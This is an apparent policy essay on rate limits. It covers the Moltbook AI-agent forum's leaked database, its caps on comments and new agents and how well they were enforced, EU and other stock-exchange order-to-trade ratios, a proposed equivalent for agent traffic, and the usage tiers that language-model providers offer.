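On January 31, the security company Wiz told Moltbook that its database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Moltbook had no rate limit on registration, so a short program could register millions of agents. It also could not check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person with a script.

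Most of these accounts probably never posted, since Ayan found only about 175,000 active agents in two months. But each account had its own quota. Around this time Moltbook introduced a cap of 100 comments a day per account, which allowed an owner with 88 agents to write 8,800 comments a day and all 1.5 million agents together to write 150 million.

The database also contained every agent's API key. Anyone who copied the keys could post as any agent and use its quota, or spread their own messages over thousands of agents' quotas. Outsiders could also rewrite posts directly in the database, which bypassed any limit on the API. Some private messages between agents contained keys for OpenAI's services, so the leak exposed quotas on other platforms too. Moltbook repaired the database within about three hours of Wiz's first message. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports an outage of about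 44 hours in early February, after which Moltbook's agents needed new keys.

Moltbook has a rule of one agent per person. Owners claim an agent by confirming an email address and publishing a code on the social network X. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of them to just one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But the accounts are weak evidence of how many people were involved, because about 71 percent had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers. The Decoder reports that researchers at Zenity Labs found the rule trivial to evade.

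### A comment cap with no visible effect

Zerhoudi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Passau in Germany, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They also compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes. For each one, they compared the traffic in the weeks before and after:

| Date in 2026 | Change in the files | Change in the traffic |
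|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day for each agent, 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| February 5 | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment down from 90 to 32 percent |
| February 8 | Caps on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent down 88 percent |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community, "general" | Cryptocurrency posts there down 83 percent |
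| February 25 | Puzzles before publication, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts up 160 percent |
| About March 1 | Redesigned instructions for visits | Posts down 48 percent |

The researchers conclude that hard constraints, such as rate limits and content filters, change behaviour immediately, while soft guidance, such as advice to vote for good posts, has no effect until it becomes a step in the agents' checklist. But a rate limit is a hard constraint only if the server refuses anything over the limit, and the files record only the rules that Moltbook announced, not whether the server enforced them.

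Agents that followed the schedule would rarely have reached the comment cap, since two comments at every half-hourly visit add up to 96 a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that an influx of new agents hid any effect of the cap. A simpler explanation is that Moltbook did not enforce it consistently.

Li found that four accounts wrote 118,199 comments on February 5, five days after the cap appeared in the files. The cap would have allowed them 400 in total. In the data from Passau, one agent made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. No agent in Ayan's longer collection wrote more than 10,235 posts, so most of the 58,995 must have been comments, far more than the 4,000 the cap would allow in 40 days.

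### Four accounts with a third of the comments

The four accounts wrote 32.4 percent of the comments Li analysed from the platform's first days. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li takes this as a sign that one person controlled all four, although the varied wording of their comments did not support that.

Their share then fell from 32.1 percent to 0.5 percent. According to the paper's abstract, the fall followed "platform intervention", while according to its discussion, the accounts "effectively shut down after February 5". If Moltbook did block them, that was a ban on four accounts, not a cap on what every account may send.

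Part of the fall may also come from a change in how Li collected the data. Li tried to collect every comment until February 5, then mainly collected comments from posts that already had at least 20 comments. The four accounts had concentrated on new posts with few votes, so the later sample could have missed some of their comments. The 32.4 percent is a share of Li's whole sample, which contained 11.6 percent of the comments posted in the platform's first two weeks.

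Other accounts also far exceeded the cap. One wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours on February 5, and another wrote 6,705, most often three seconds apart. The author's name was missing from 39 percent of the collected comments, so nobody can tell how many accounts wrote them.

### Caps on new agents

The caps of February 8 gave each agent three posts, 20 comments and one new community in its first 24 hours. They are the strongest evidence that Zerhoudi and colleagues offer for hard constraints, because the average newcomer's first-day actions fell by 88 percent. The totals are less impressive, since many more agents arrived in the week after the change. The last two rows of this table multiply the researchers' averages by the number of new agents:

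| | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agents | 24,478 | 68,629 | +180% |
| First-day actions per new agent | 32.91 | 3.96 | −88% |
| First-day posts per new agent | 3.78 | 3.57 | −6% |
| All first-day actions | about 806,000 | about 272,000 | −66% |
| All first-day posts | about 93,000 | about 245,000 | +165% |

New agents together published about 2.6 times as many posts under the caps as before. The average of 3.57 posts is above the stated maximum of three. Perhaps the server did not enforce the cap, or the researchers and the server counted the first day from different moments, for example the researchers from the first post and the server from registration.

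Almost all of the drop in actions was therefore a drop in comments, from about 29 per new agent to about 0.4. A cap of 20 could cause this drop on its own only if a few agents had previously written nearly all the comments. For example, if 2 percent of new agents had written about 1,500 comments each and the rest none, limiting those few to 20 would lower the average to 0.4.

But in the Passau data, comments across the whole platform also fell in the same days, from a peak of 2.2 million a day between February 4 and 6 to fewer than 10,000 a day on February 11 and 12. Caps on what agents can do in their first 24 hours can't explain why older agents stopped commenting.

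The newcomers had also changed. Outside developers had created a way to issue cryptocurrency through Moltbook posts. When an agent posted a short line of code, a program elsewhere read it and credited the agent with currency. Agents that visited only to claim currency had no reason to comment. Ayan found that 73,750 agents published their first post on February 9, the day after the caps appeared, and that 96 percent of the day's 371,221 posts were currency claims.

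February 9 was the busiest day for posts in the 61 days that Ayan studied. Even if the caps had been perfectly enforced, that day's 73,750 newcomers could have made more than 221,000 posts. The caps may have restrained some individual newcomers, but they did not control the total volume of posts.

### Puzzles before publication

The ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community was a sentence in the instructions. Promotional posts fell from 24,055 a day to 4,167, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. By these figures, all other posts there fell by about 79 percent, so most of the drop in promotion probably had another cause.

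On February 25, Moltbook updated its instructions to require agents to solve a disguised arithmetic puzzle before each post became publicly visible. The same update relaxed its advice to be very selective about following other agents. Posts then rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the puzzles failed to reduce spam.

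A puzzle is unlikely to have made agents post more, and the comparison can't separate the puzzle's effect from that of the new advice on following. The posts' verification status suggests that the puzzle may have held back much of the surge. Verified posts rose by only about a fifth, from roughly 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while pending posts rose sixfold, from 3,500 to 21,100. The share of posts that were verified fell from 60.3 to 27.6 percent, and the share still pending rose from 28.7 to 66.8 percent.

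*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a one-week study in which researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook, explains what "pending" can mean. When an agent fails a puzzle or lets it expire, its post stays hidden from the public but still appears in the agent's own log. If most pending posts were of this kind, the 160 percent rise consisted mainly of attempts that few readers saw. But the status categories were already in use before February 25, so Moltbook may have introduced some form of check earlier, which would make the comparison less reliable.

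The puzzles did not keep out all spam. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past agent verification to run high-volume spam campaigns.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* also contains direct evidence that Moltbook's server enforced some limits. When the researchers' agents hit these limits, their scheduled sessions kept running but produced nothing visible, and the researchers sometimes had to intervene. A limit like this protects the forum, but the agent's owner may keep paying for sessions that achieve nothing.

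### A request to post less

In about March 1's redesign of its instructions for agents, Moltbook added a sentence telling them not to post merely because some time had passed. Daily posts then fell 48 percent, from 33,868 to 17,616. Zerhoudi and colleagues count this among the successes of hard constraints, but no server enforced the new sentence, so agents could ignore it. If that sentence caused the drop, it is evidence that agents can respond to a written request, at least when it is in the instructions they download and follow at every visit.

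The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had only four days of data after the change, and the earlier level was unusually high after the surge of late February. Even after the fall, there were 17,616 posts a day, 45 percent more than in the week before the puzzles. Other parts of the redesign had little effect in those four days. Agents were now supposed to prioritize replies on their own posts, but the share of threads in which the original author took part went from 13.1 to 12.7 percent.

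Changing the instructions has an advantage over capping each account because it can slow every agent that follows them, no matter how many each owner has. But it doesn't slow scripts that never download the instructions, such as those that probably ran the four accounts of February 5.

### What the comparisons can't show

None of these comparisons has a control group of similar agents that kept the old rules. The periods also overlap, so the week after Moltbook introduced half-hourly visits includes the caps on new agents, and the week before includes the comment cap and the outage. Some dates are approximate, since the first archived copy of the March redesign is from March 5.

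Moltbook's limits on reading data left researchers with less complete records. According to Ayan, the API allowed about 100 requests a minute and returned roughly 100 comments for each. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) describe a collector that requested 50 posts every two minutes, or at most 36,000 a day. They estimate that it caught fewer than a tenth of the posts on February 9. The highest daily count that Zerhoudi and colleagues report, 148,897 posts, is less than half of that day's total in Ayan's data. The records are therefore least complete for the surges in posting that rate limits were supposed to control.

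Moltbook could test a cap properly by applying it to a random half of new agents. Researchers could also use the existing data to check whether many agents stopped at exactly three posts and resumed after their first 24 hours, as they should have if the server refused a newcomer's fourth post. That would test the February caps better than comparing averages.

### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the forum reported 2.92 million registered agents on October 1, of which 214,000, or 7.3 percent, were verified and linked to a person. Owners still confirm an email address and publish a code on X, agents may still have to solve a puzzle before a post appears, and the recommended interval between visits remains 30 minutes.

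The current numerical caps are harder to establish, but the traffic gives some idea of how loose they have been. Cha and Kim (2026) collected 202,213 posts from April 19 to May 3 for *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*. One account published 6,384 of them, about 426 a day or one every 3.4 minutes. Any cap on established accounts at the time was either higher than that or did not apply to this one.

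Only 3,479 accounts published anything in those 15 days, far fewer than joined on February 9 alone. In a sample of posts from June to September that Exame analysed, ten accounts had written 52 percent, compared with 6 percent for the ten most active accounts in the forum's early weeks.

A cap on each account would affect this traffic more than it did in February, when tens of thousands of newcomers each sent a few posts. If Moltbook had allowed only one post per half-hourly visit, or 48 a day, the busiest account in Cha and Kim's data would have had to cut its output by almost 90 percent, unless its owner spread the posts over nine accounts.

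## Message limits and order-to-trade ratios on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges also handle heavy traffic between automated programs with different owners, but unlike Moltbook, they know which firm is responsible for each message. They limit how fast each firm can send orders. Many also limit the order-to-trade ratio, the number of orders a firm sends compared with the number that end in a trade. A firm that sends orders slowly can still exceed this limit if too few of them end in a trade.

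### Why trading programs cancel most of their orders

An order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price. It stays on the exchange's list until another trader accepts it or the sender changes or deletes it. Many automated firms are market makers, which offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices.

Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at €9.99 and sell it at €10.01. If news raises the share's value to €10.05, a faster program can buy at €10.01 and profit at the market maker's expense. The market maker therefore has to change both prices as quickly as it can. It might change them 10,000 times in a day but trade only 50 times.

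Options add to the traffic. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, so its value changes with the share's. A market maker that offers prices in 300 options on the same share may have to change all 300 prices whenever the share price moves, and other programs may revise theirs in response.

A faulty program can enter and cancel the same order all day, and a manipulator can place large orders to suggest demand, then cancel them before anyone trades against them. A message count alone doesn't distinguish either from a market maker.

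### Limits on speed

The closest equivalent to an API's rate limit is a cap on the orders per second from each member, meaning a firm that the exchange admits to trade directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have this cap, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, has the same rule. The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* lists the cap alongside measures against sudden price swings and checks on orders before they reach the market, but it doesn't give a figure for the cap. Exchanges must also be able to suspend a member's access.

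Article 48 of MiFID II, the main EU law on securities markets, also requires exchanges to be able to slow the flow of orders when their systems risk reaching capacity, according to the version published by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

European rules also require trading firms to cap the messages their programs send to an exchange and to count how often a program repeats the same strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee switches it back on. This cutoff can end a loop that a speed cap would only slow. According to Mondaq's *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026* (2026), ESMA gave national supervisors new guidance on firms' controls in February 2026.

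### How the EU calculates the ratio

The formula is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017). For each member and each instrument, such as one company's shares, the exchange calculates:

ratio = (number of orders ÷ number of transactions) − 1

The word "order" covers every message that submits, changes or deletes one, and some messages count more than once:

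| Message | Counts as |
|---|---|
| New order at a stated price | 1 |
| Deletion of that order | 1 |
| Change to that order | 2, because it replaces the old order with a new one |
| New two-sided quote (an offer to buy and an offer to sell) | 2 |
| Change to a two-sided quote | 4 |
| Pegged order, which the exchange itself moves with the market price | 1, however often it moves |

Suppose a trader adds 500 orders in a day, changes 200 of them, deletes 450 and makes 50 trades. Each change counts as two orders, so the total is 500 + 400 + 450 = 1,350 orders. The ratio is 1,350/50 − 1 = 26. If every order had led to a trade unchanged, the ratio would have been zero.

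The market maker with 10,000 changes and 50 trades has a much higher ratio, about 799. Its first quote counts as two orders and its changes count as 40,000, so the ratio is 40,002/50 − 1.

The exchange calculates a second ratio from the volume of orders and trades, which for shares means the number of shares. This catches a trader who sends few but large orders. For example, a trader might complete 20 trades of 100 shares each and place two orders for 50,000 shares, then delete both. The ratio by number is only 24/20 − 1 = 0.2. The ratio by volume is at least 50, because the trader offered at least 102,000 shares and traded 2,000. Exceeding the maximum for either ratio is a breach.

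Exchanges must calculate both ratios at least at the end of every trading session. They leave out cancellations that follow a lost connection or the use of a kill switch, which deletes a firm's orders in an emergency. Counting these cancellations could penalize a firm for stopping a runaway program.

A member that makes no trades at all would require a division by zero. ESMA's *Order to Trade Ratio (OTR)* (2017), a published answer to a question about such cases, tells exchanges to treat the limit as a maximum number of orders without a trade. If the limit is 10, a member should send no more than 10 orders before its first trade. (The formula itself is slightly more generous, since 11 orders and one trade give a ratio of exactly 10.)

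### What a ratio does to a loop

A ratio limit in effect gives a member a message allowance that grows only when a trade takes place. With a limit of R, a member can send R + 1 counted messages per trade, whether in a second or over a whole day. A loop that produces no trades therefore uses up its allowance however slowly it runs.

An order-to-trade limit can catch a runaway loop that is too slow to trigger a speed cap. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs that raised each other's prices for a book about flies. Each program changed its price only once a day, and neither seller sold the book. If Amazon had applied the EU formula with a limit of 50 orders without a trade, the listing would have counted as one order and each price change as two, so each seller would have exceeded the limit on its 25th change. Starting from $134.97, the higher price would have been around $50,000 by then,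 which is still far too much for the book but well below the $23.7 million it reached.

The EU version of the ratio would still have missed this loop, because the count restarts with every session and two counted messages a day never reach 50. Exchanges also calculate the ratio at the end of the session, when a fast loop may already have done its damage. To stop both slow and fast loops, an exchange would need to update the ratio after every message and carry the count over from one session to the next until a trade occurs.

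A limit on the order-to-trade ratio does not stop programs from trading with each other in a loop. If two programs keep selling the same 100 shares back and forth, every order leads to a trade and both programs' ratios stay at zero. Measures against sudden price swings or the firms' own limits on repeated strategies would have to stop the loop.

Splitting traffic over several accounts helps a sender much less under a ratio than under a speed cap. If the trader with 1,350 orders and 50 trades divides them equally among ten accounts, each account has 135 orders and five trades, and the ratio is still 26. However, each additional account provides a fresh allowance before its first trade. With a limit of 50, an owner with 88 accounts, the average on Moltbook in January, could send 4,400 messages without completing anything.

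A trader can also lower the ratio by making tiny trades. Another 50 trades of one share each would reduce the same trader's ratio from 26 to 13 (1,400/100 − 1). They would hardly affect the ratio by volume, which is a good reason to calculate both.

### Limits that members rarely reach

The EU prescribes the formula but leaves the maximum to each exchange. For ESMA's *Final report on algorithmic trading* (2021), the authority collected the maximums that trading venues applied and found enormous differences:

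| | Lowest limit by number | Highest limit by number |
|---|---|---|
| Market makers | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Other members | 50 | 5,000 |

A market maker that made ten trades under the highest limit could send about 50 million messages for a single instrument. The market maker with a ratio of 799 would be well within the strictest limit for market makers, but an ordinary member with the same ratio would be far over a limit of 50. The limits by volume also varied, from €1,000 to €125 million for ordinary members. These are harder to interpret because they are given in euros, and a ratio has no currency.

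Most venues that answered ESMA's questionnaire reported no breaches or very few in 2019. Some respondents to ESMA's consultation saw this as evidence that firms test and monitor their programs properly, but many limits may also be so high that almost nobody would reach them. The number of breaches doesn't show which explanation is right, but the distribution of members' ratios could. If many members stayed just under the limit, it would probably be influencing their behaviour, but it would have very little effect if most had ratios of 30 under a limit of 5,000.

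ESMA had proposed setting common maximum ratios for each type of asset to provide similar protection across the EU. Most respondents objected, arguing that a suitable ratio depends on how actively an instrument trades on a particular market, and that each exchange should set its own limits because it knows its local market. Some also warned that a strict cap would prevent market makers from competing for the best price, and several saw no clear evidence that the different limits left investors with unequal protection. The few supporters wanted more consistent protection and considered the ratio useful for preventing overload.

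ESMA dropped the proposal. It accepted that exchanges are better placed to set the limits, but said that this freedom should not make the system redundant and that exchanges should be able to show that their limits reduce unexecuted orders.

The same review lists seven trading outages between April 2020 and June 2021. ESMA gives causes for five of them, including software faults and a failure in a login system, and none began with a member sending too many orders. This could mean that the limits work or that the risk was small even without them. One of the five was an attack in August 2020 that flooded several European exchanges with traffic and halted trading for an hour or two in most cases. An order-to-trade ratio can't prevent such an attack, because the attackers don't need to be members or send any orders.

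### Charging for excess messages

An exchange can also allow excess orders and charge for them. Article 48 of MiFID II permits a higher fee for an order that the sender later cancels than for one that trades. It also permits higher fees for members with a high ratio of cancelled to executed orders, to reflect the extra load on the exchange's systems.

Exchanges may take into account how long an order was available before it was cancelled, since an offer that lasts a minute gives others more opportunity to trade than one that lasts a millisecond. According to ESMA's review, the vast majority did not do this and instead charged a penalty to members that exceeded a daily ratio. The threshold usually depended on the type of asset, and often on whether the member was an active market maker.

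Who pays depends heavily on how the fee is designed. Suppose an exchange charges one cent for every counted message. The trader with 1,350 messages pays €13.50, or 27 cents per trade. The market maker with 40,002 messages pays about €400, or €8 per trade. If the market maker earns one cent a share on trades of 100 shares, it makes €1 per trade before the fee. It would therefore have to update its prices less often, offer worse prices or stop trading.

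Now suppose the exchange charges one cent per message, but only for messages above a ratio of 20, or 10,000 for market makers. The ordinary trader can send 21 × 50 = 1,050 messages for free and pays €3 for the other 300. The market maker pays nothing. The first fee would reduce traffic more, but much of the reduction would come from the firms that supply prices to everyone else. The second would not affect those firms or most of the traffic. A study of one kind of fee may therefore be of little use in predicting the effects of the other, even if both exchanges describe their charge as a measure against excessive orders.

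### Deciding which messages are useful

India has moved further towards judging individual orders by their likely usefulness. Business Standard's *Sebi eases order-to-trade ratio framework for algorithmic trading* (2026) reports that Sebi, the country's market regulator, relaxed its penalties for high ratios in February after exchanges and others complained. Designated market makers' automated orders no longer count towards the ratio when they are placed for market making.

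Sebi also widened the price range in which orders for options on shares are exempt from the penalty calculation. The range used to be 0.75 percent either side of the last traded price, according to Business Today's *New Sebi rule for stock market* (2026). Since April 6, it has been 40 percent or 20 rupees either side, whichever is larger. For an option that last traded at 100 rupees, the exempt range grew from 99.25–100.75 rupees to 60–140. For one that last traded at 10 rupees, it now includes every price up to 30.

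The reasoning is that an order close to the market price has a realistic chance of leading to a trade, while one far from it may only add traffic. But a program that enters and deletes an order at 99 rupees thousands of times is now exempt too, because the rule is based on how plausible each order is and doesn't account for repetition, which is what makes a loop harmful. India kept the narrower range for shares and futures.

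American exchanges have tried to judge the purpose of orders directly. Early in 2026, the options exchange Cboe proposed a rule requiring traders to submit orders only to make genuine trades or for other legitimate purposes. The proposal listed 11 purposes that Cboe considers illegitimate and closely followed existing rules on futures exchanges, including Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) Rule 575 (Kemnitz, 2026, *SEC Hits Pause On Cboe's New Disruptive Trading Rule*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, paused the proposal to allow public comments after trading firms complained that parts were vague.

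National Law Review's *Cboe Defends Proposed Disruptive Trading Rule in Response to Industry Pushback* (2026) describes a dispute over whether recklessness should be enough to prove that a trader intended to disrupt the market. The question would be even more important for agents, because their owners may not have intended them to exchange thousands of messages but may have ignored an obvious risk that they would. Cboe said it would consider combining overlapping provisions on message traffic and explicitly requiring intent in some provisions on messages that nobody can act on. It also maintained that its existing rules already let it punish nearly all of this conduct.

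The EU's ratio formula appears to have stayed the same since ESMA's review. ESMA proposed changes to several related standards in April 2025, but Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025) does not list the formula among their subjects, which include circuit breakers (trading halts after a sharp price movement).

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the rules for exchanges from MiFID II, which each country writes into its own law, to a regulation that applies directly. The Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026), a discussion paper for national governments, notes that countries could then no longer add their own requirements for running an exchange. The duty to limit the order-to-trade ratio would presumably move with the other rules, but the move alone would not change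 how exchanges calculate it.

### Why exchanges can enforce these limits

Exchanges can enforce message limits more easily than a service that accepts agents from anyone. They admit firms as members, so they can bill a firm for excess messages or suspend it for ignoring the rules, and a suspended firm can't rejoin just by using a new email address.

Under Article 48, a member is also responsible for orders that clients send through its connection, including those from clients' programs, and only authorised investment firms and banks may give clients this access. The exchange must be able to stop one client's orders without stopping the member's other trading. Members must also mark orders that come from algorithms and identify the algorithm and the person who initiated the order. If a service for agents had similar rules, an owner with ten agents would have to declare all ten, and the service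 could block a single faulty one.

Moltbook would have struggled to collect a fee for excess messages, because it knew owners only by an email address and an account on X. Companies that sell access to language models are more like exchanges, because they have payment details and can charge or suspend customers. However, opening a new account with one of these companies is still much easier than becoming a member of an exchange.

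Stock exchanges can also tell which messages led to a trade, because they match buyers with sellers themselves and so have a reliable record of every trade. A service that carries messages between agents may have no record of whether the agents achieved what they set out to do, such as finding a parcel or agreeing on a refund.

### A possible ratio for agents

The EU formula could be adapted to measure wasted traffic between agents, although this is an inference from trading rules and would need testing. The service would count messages, including retries, and divide by the number of completed tasks. For the shop and the carrier, a completed task could be a delivery, a refund or a closed claim in the carrier's records.

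Suppose the shop's agent normally sends 150 messages a day and settles 30 cases, which gives a ratio of 150/30 − 1 = 4. If it gets into the endless exchange about the missing parcel, it sends another 4,320 messages a day, half of the 8,640 exchanged. Its ratio rises to 4,470/30 − 1 = 148, while its rate of three messages a minute in that conversation still looks harmless.

The same loop could go unnoticed at a large shop. With 30,000 normal messages and 6,000 settled cases a day, the extra 4,320 messages would raise the ratio only from 4 to about 4.7. The carrier should therefore calculate the ratio for each parcel, much as exchanges calculate it for each instrument. A parcel has no completed task until its case is settled, so ESMA's rule for members without trades would apply. If the limit were 30 messages, the shop's agent would reach it after ten minutes, and the carrier could pass the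 case to a person.

Other parts of the formula could be useful. A change to an earlier request could count as two messages, because the receiving agent has to abandon the old task and start a new one. Language-model tokens could replace volume, so that an agent couldn't avoid the limit by packing its questions into a few very long messages. A request to report any change in a parcel's status could count once, like a pegged order, no matter how many updates the carrier sends. This would give the shop a reason to ask for updates once instead of checking every ten seconds.

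The hardest part would be deciding what counts as a completed task. Two agents with the same owner could report thousands of invented tasks to each other, just as tiny trades can lower a trader's ratio. The service would need evidence that costs money to fake, such as a payment or a delivery record from a company that neither agent controls. Some useful work also produces no such evidence. An agent that compares prices in 50 shops and buys from one sends at least 49 requests that lead to no purchase, and one that monitors a website for faults may find none for months. Such agents would need higher limits, as market makers do, and the service would have to check that they do the work that qualifies them.

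## Higher limits for customers who spend more

Stock exchanges give market makers higher limits because of the work they do. Companies that sell access to language models mostly raise a customer's limits in steps, called usage tiers, based on how much the customer has paid and, in some cases, how long it has been a customer.

### How customers move up

OpenAI has three paid tiers. A customer enters the lowest, Build, by buying $5 of credit, and moves up automatically to Launch after buying $100 in total and to Grow after $500. No tier has a waiting period. The tiers limit monthly use to $500, $5,000 and $200,000 respectively. In late September 2026, OpenAI still had five paid tiers, and the highest required $1,000.

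Anthropic assigns tiers automatically, based on an organisation's usage history and "account standing", and doesn't publish how much a customer must spend to move up. New customers may start in an Evaluation tier, with lower limits than the standard ones, before they reach the Start, Build and Scale tiers. In 2025, customers reached the highest tier by spending $400, as Willison noted in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*.

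Google sells its Gemini models through two services that assign customers to tiers differently. On the Gemini API, Google puts customers in Tier 1 once they link a billing account. Tier 2 requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment, and Tier 3 requires $1,000 and 30 days. Google Cloud instead bases tiers on spending over the last 30 days, so customers presumably have to keep spending to keep their tier.

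The table gives the limits per minute for one model from each company:

| Model | As of | Lowest standard paid tier | Highest published tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | November 24, 2026 | 5,000 requests, 1 million tokens | 15,000 requests, 40 million tokens |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | December 1, 2026 | 4,000 requests, 2 million input and 400,000 output tokens | 13,000 requests, 10 million input and 2 million output tokens |
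| Gemini 4 Argon on Google Cloud | October 23, 2026 | 500,000 tokens | 10 million tokens |

Limits don't rise in proportion to payment. Between OpenAI's Build and Grow tiers, the required credit rises 100-fold, the token limit 40-fold and the request limit only threefold. The limit for batch jobs, which OpenAI processes later at half price, rises 5,000-fold, from 3 million queued tokens to 15 billion, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

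Google Cloud's figures are thresholds that customers can exceed when there is spare capacity. When demand is high, Google Cloud throttles traffic above the thresholds first. It doesn't guarantee capacity for traffic below them, so a customer within its threshold can still receive a 429 error.

OpenAI narrowed the gap between its tiers in 2025, when it raised the GPT-5 limit for its lowest paid tier from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000. The highest tier's limit of 40 million had been over 1,300 times as high as the lowest paid tier's, and the increase reduced this to 80 times. In the forum thread *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*, a developer welcomed the change but complained that some other models still had the 30,000 limit, at which even a single call could fail.

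### What the gap buys

One million calls take almost 14 days at 50 a minute and a little over four hours at 4,000 a minute. Even the lowest tier in the table for Claude Opus 5.5 allows 4,000 a minute, but long calls reach the token limit first. If each call to GPT-6 Astra uses 10,000 tokens, nearly all of them input, a Build customer can make 100 calls a minute and would need about seven days for a million. A Grow customer can make 4,000 a minute and would need a little over four hours.

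The Build customer couldn't continue for seven days. Astra's standard price is $10 per million input tokens, so each call costs at least ten cents. At full speed, the customer would reach the monthly spending limit of $500 after about 50 minutes and 5,000 calls. All million calls would cost about $100,000, which is within the Grow customer's limit. Grow's monthly spending limit is 400 times Build's and its token limit is 40 times Build's, so the spending limit matters more for large jobs.

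Google also limits how fast some Gemini API customers can spend, to $10 in any ten minutes on Tier 1 and $200 on higher tiers. At two cents a call, a Tier 1 customer could make 50 calls a minute, the slower of the two speeds above. At that rate, the customer would reach the tier's monthly cap of $250 in a little over four hours.

### Faster replies and reserved capacity

Customers can also pay for faster replies. OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a service that is up to 2.5 times as fast as standard and costs twice as much for Astra. It shares the standard rate limit, so a customer gets each reply sooner but can't request more of them per minute. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may process some of that customer's Fast requests at the standard speed and price.

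OpenAI also offers an Ultrafast mode, which runs on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras. OpenAI reports speeds of up to 750 output tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Previewing Ultrafast*). According to *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, this is up to 14 times the standard speed, but capacity was limited and OpenAI planned to choose customers by "workload fit and availability". OpenAI has since opened the mode to all users of Astra (*Using GPT-6*). The mode costs $60 per million input tokens and $300 per million output tokens, six times the standard price (*Flagship models*).

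Anthropic's fast mode has separate rate limits from the standard ones, so it adds to a customer's total quota as well as speeding up replies. Requests to Google's priority service on the Gemini API count towards the customer's ordinary limit instead of adding to it, and are capped by default at 0.3 times that limit. A customer with a limit of 1,000 requests a minute could send only 300 of them as priority requests.

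Reserved capacity protects a customer when many others want the same model. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets enterprise customers reserve a fixed amount of use per minute, measured in dollars. If a customer reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75, the reservation covers $2 and OpenAI charges the other 75 cents at the normal rate. The reservation adds to the customer's rate limits and remains available at peak times. Reserving $2 a minute for 30 days would cost $86,400 before any discounts.

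Anthropic's equivalent is Priority Tier. Customers commit to a period, a model and a number of tokens per minute, according to Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*. Google Cloud sells dedicated capacity as Provisioned Throughput.

Subscriptions need a different kind of limit because customers pay a flat fee, so extra messages bring the provider no extra income. The vendor Yotta Labs (2026) reports in its guide to Astra's prices that ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans include Astra with a weekly or monthly message cap. A weekly cap lets a programmer work intensively for a day, but a runaway agent sending three messages a minute would use up a weekly cap of 3,000 (an assumed figure) in under 17 hours.

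### When a higher limit decides the outcome

Whether a higher limit helps an agent beat a competitor depends on how much of its work it can do in parallel. If a task needs N calls and the limit allows R a minute, the calls take at least N/R minutes. If k of the steps must run one after another and each takes t minutes, the task also takes at least k × t minutes. The task's minimum time is the larger of these two times.

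Suppose two agents search 100,000 second-hand listings for an underpriced watch, and the first to find it buys it. The listings don't depend on one another, so an agent can examine many at once. The search takes almost 17 hours at 100 calls a minute and 25 minutes at 4,000 calls a minute. The agent with the higher limit would probably win even if its model were several times slower.

Now suppose an agent has to haggle over the watch and write 20 replies of 500 tokens, each in response to the seller's last message. Writing them takes about three minutes at the standard speed implied by OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 54 tokens a second, and 13 seconds at 750 tokens a second. A higher tier wouldn't help, because even the lowest tiers in the table allow thousands of requests a minute.

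Network delay rarely matters while a model has to write each reply. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a latency of 1.1 seconds and a speed of 84 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply takes about seven seconds. Moving the agent closer to the server might save a tenth of a second. That saving could still decide the outcome if both agents had prepared a simple program that bought any watch below a set price without consulting a model, because the two programs would compete in milliseconds, as trading programs do.

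### The case for tiers

Like other rate limits, tiers help ration limited hardware. Google says in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that it relies on tiers to manage total load and help ensure "equitable API access". Tiers also let a provider offer large quotas to established customers without offering them to everyone who opens an account.

A payment history is some evidence that a customer is genuine. Anthropic says its low starting limits help it prevent fraud and abuse. Google's waiting periods may be especially useful against stolen credit cards, because a thief can spend $1,000 immediately but must still wait 30 days. OpenAI's published conditions provide less protection of this kind, since $500 of credit is enough to reach the Grow tier on the first day.

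Heavy users also pay for each request, and this income can fund more hardware. The entry price is low enough that a student with $500 could have the same published limits for Astra as a large company, although using them fully would cost at least $400 a minute.

### The case against

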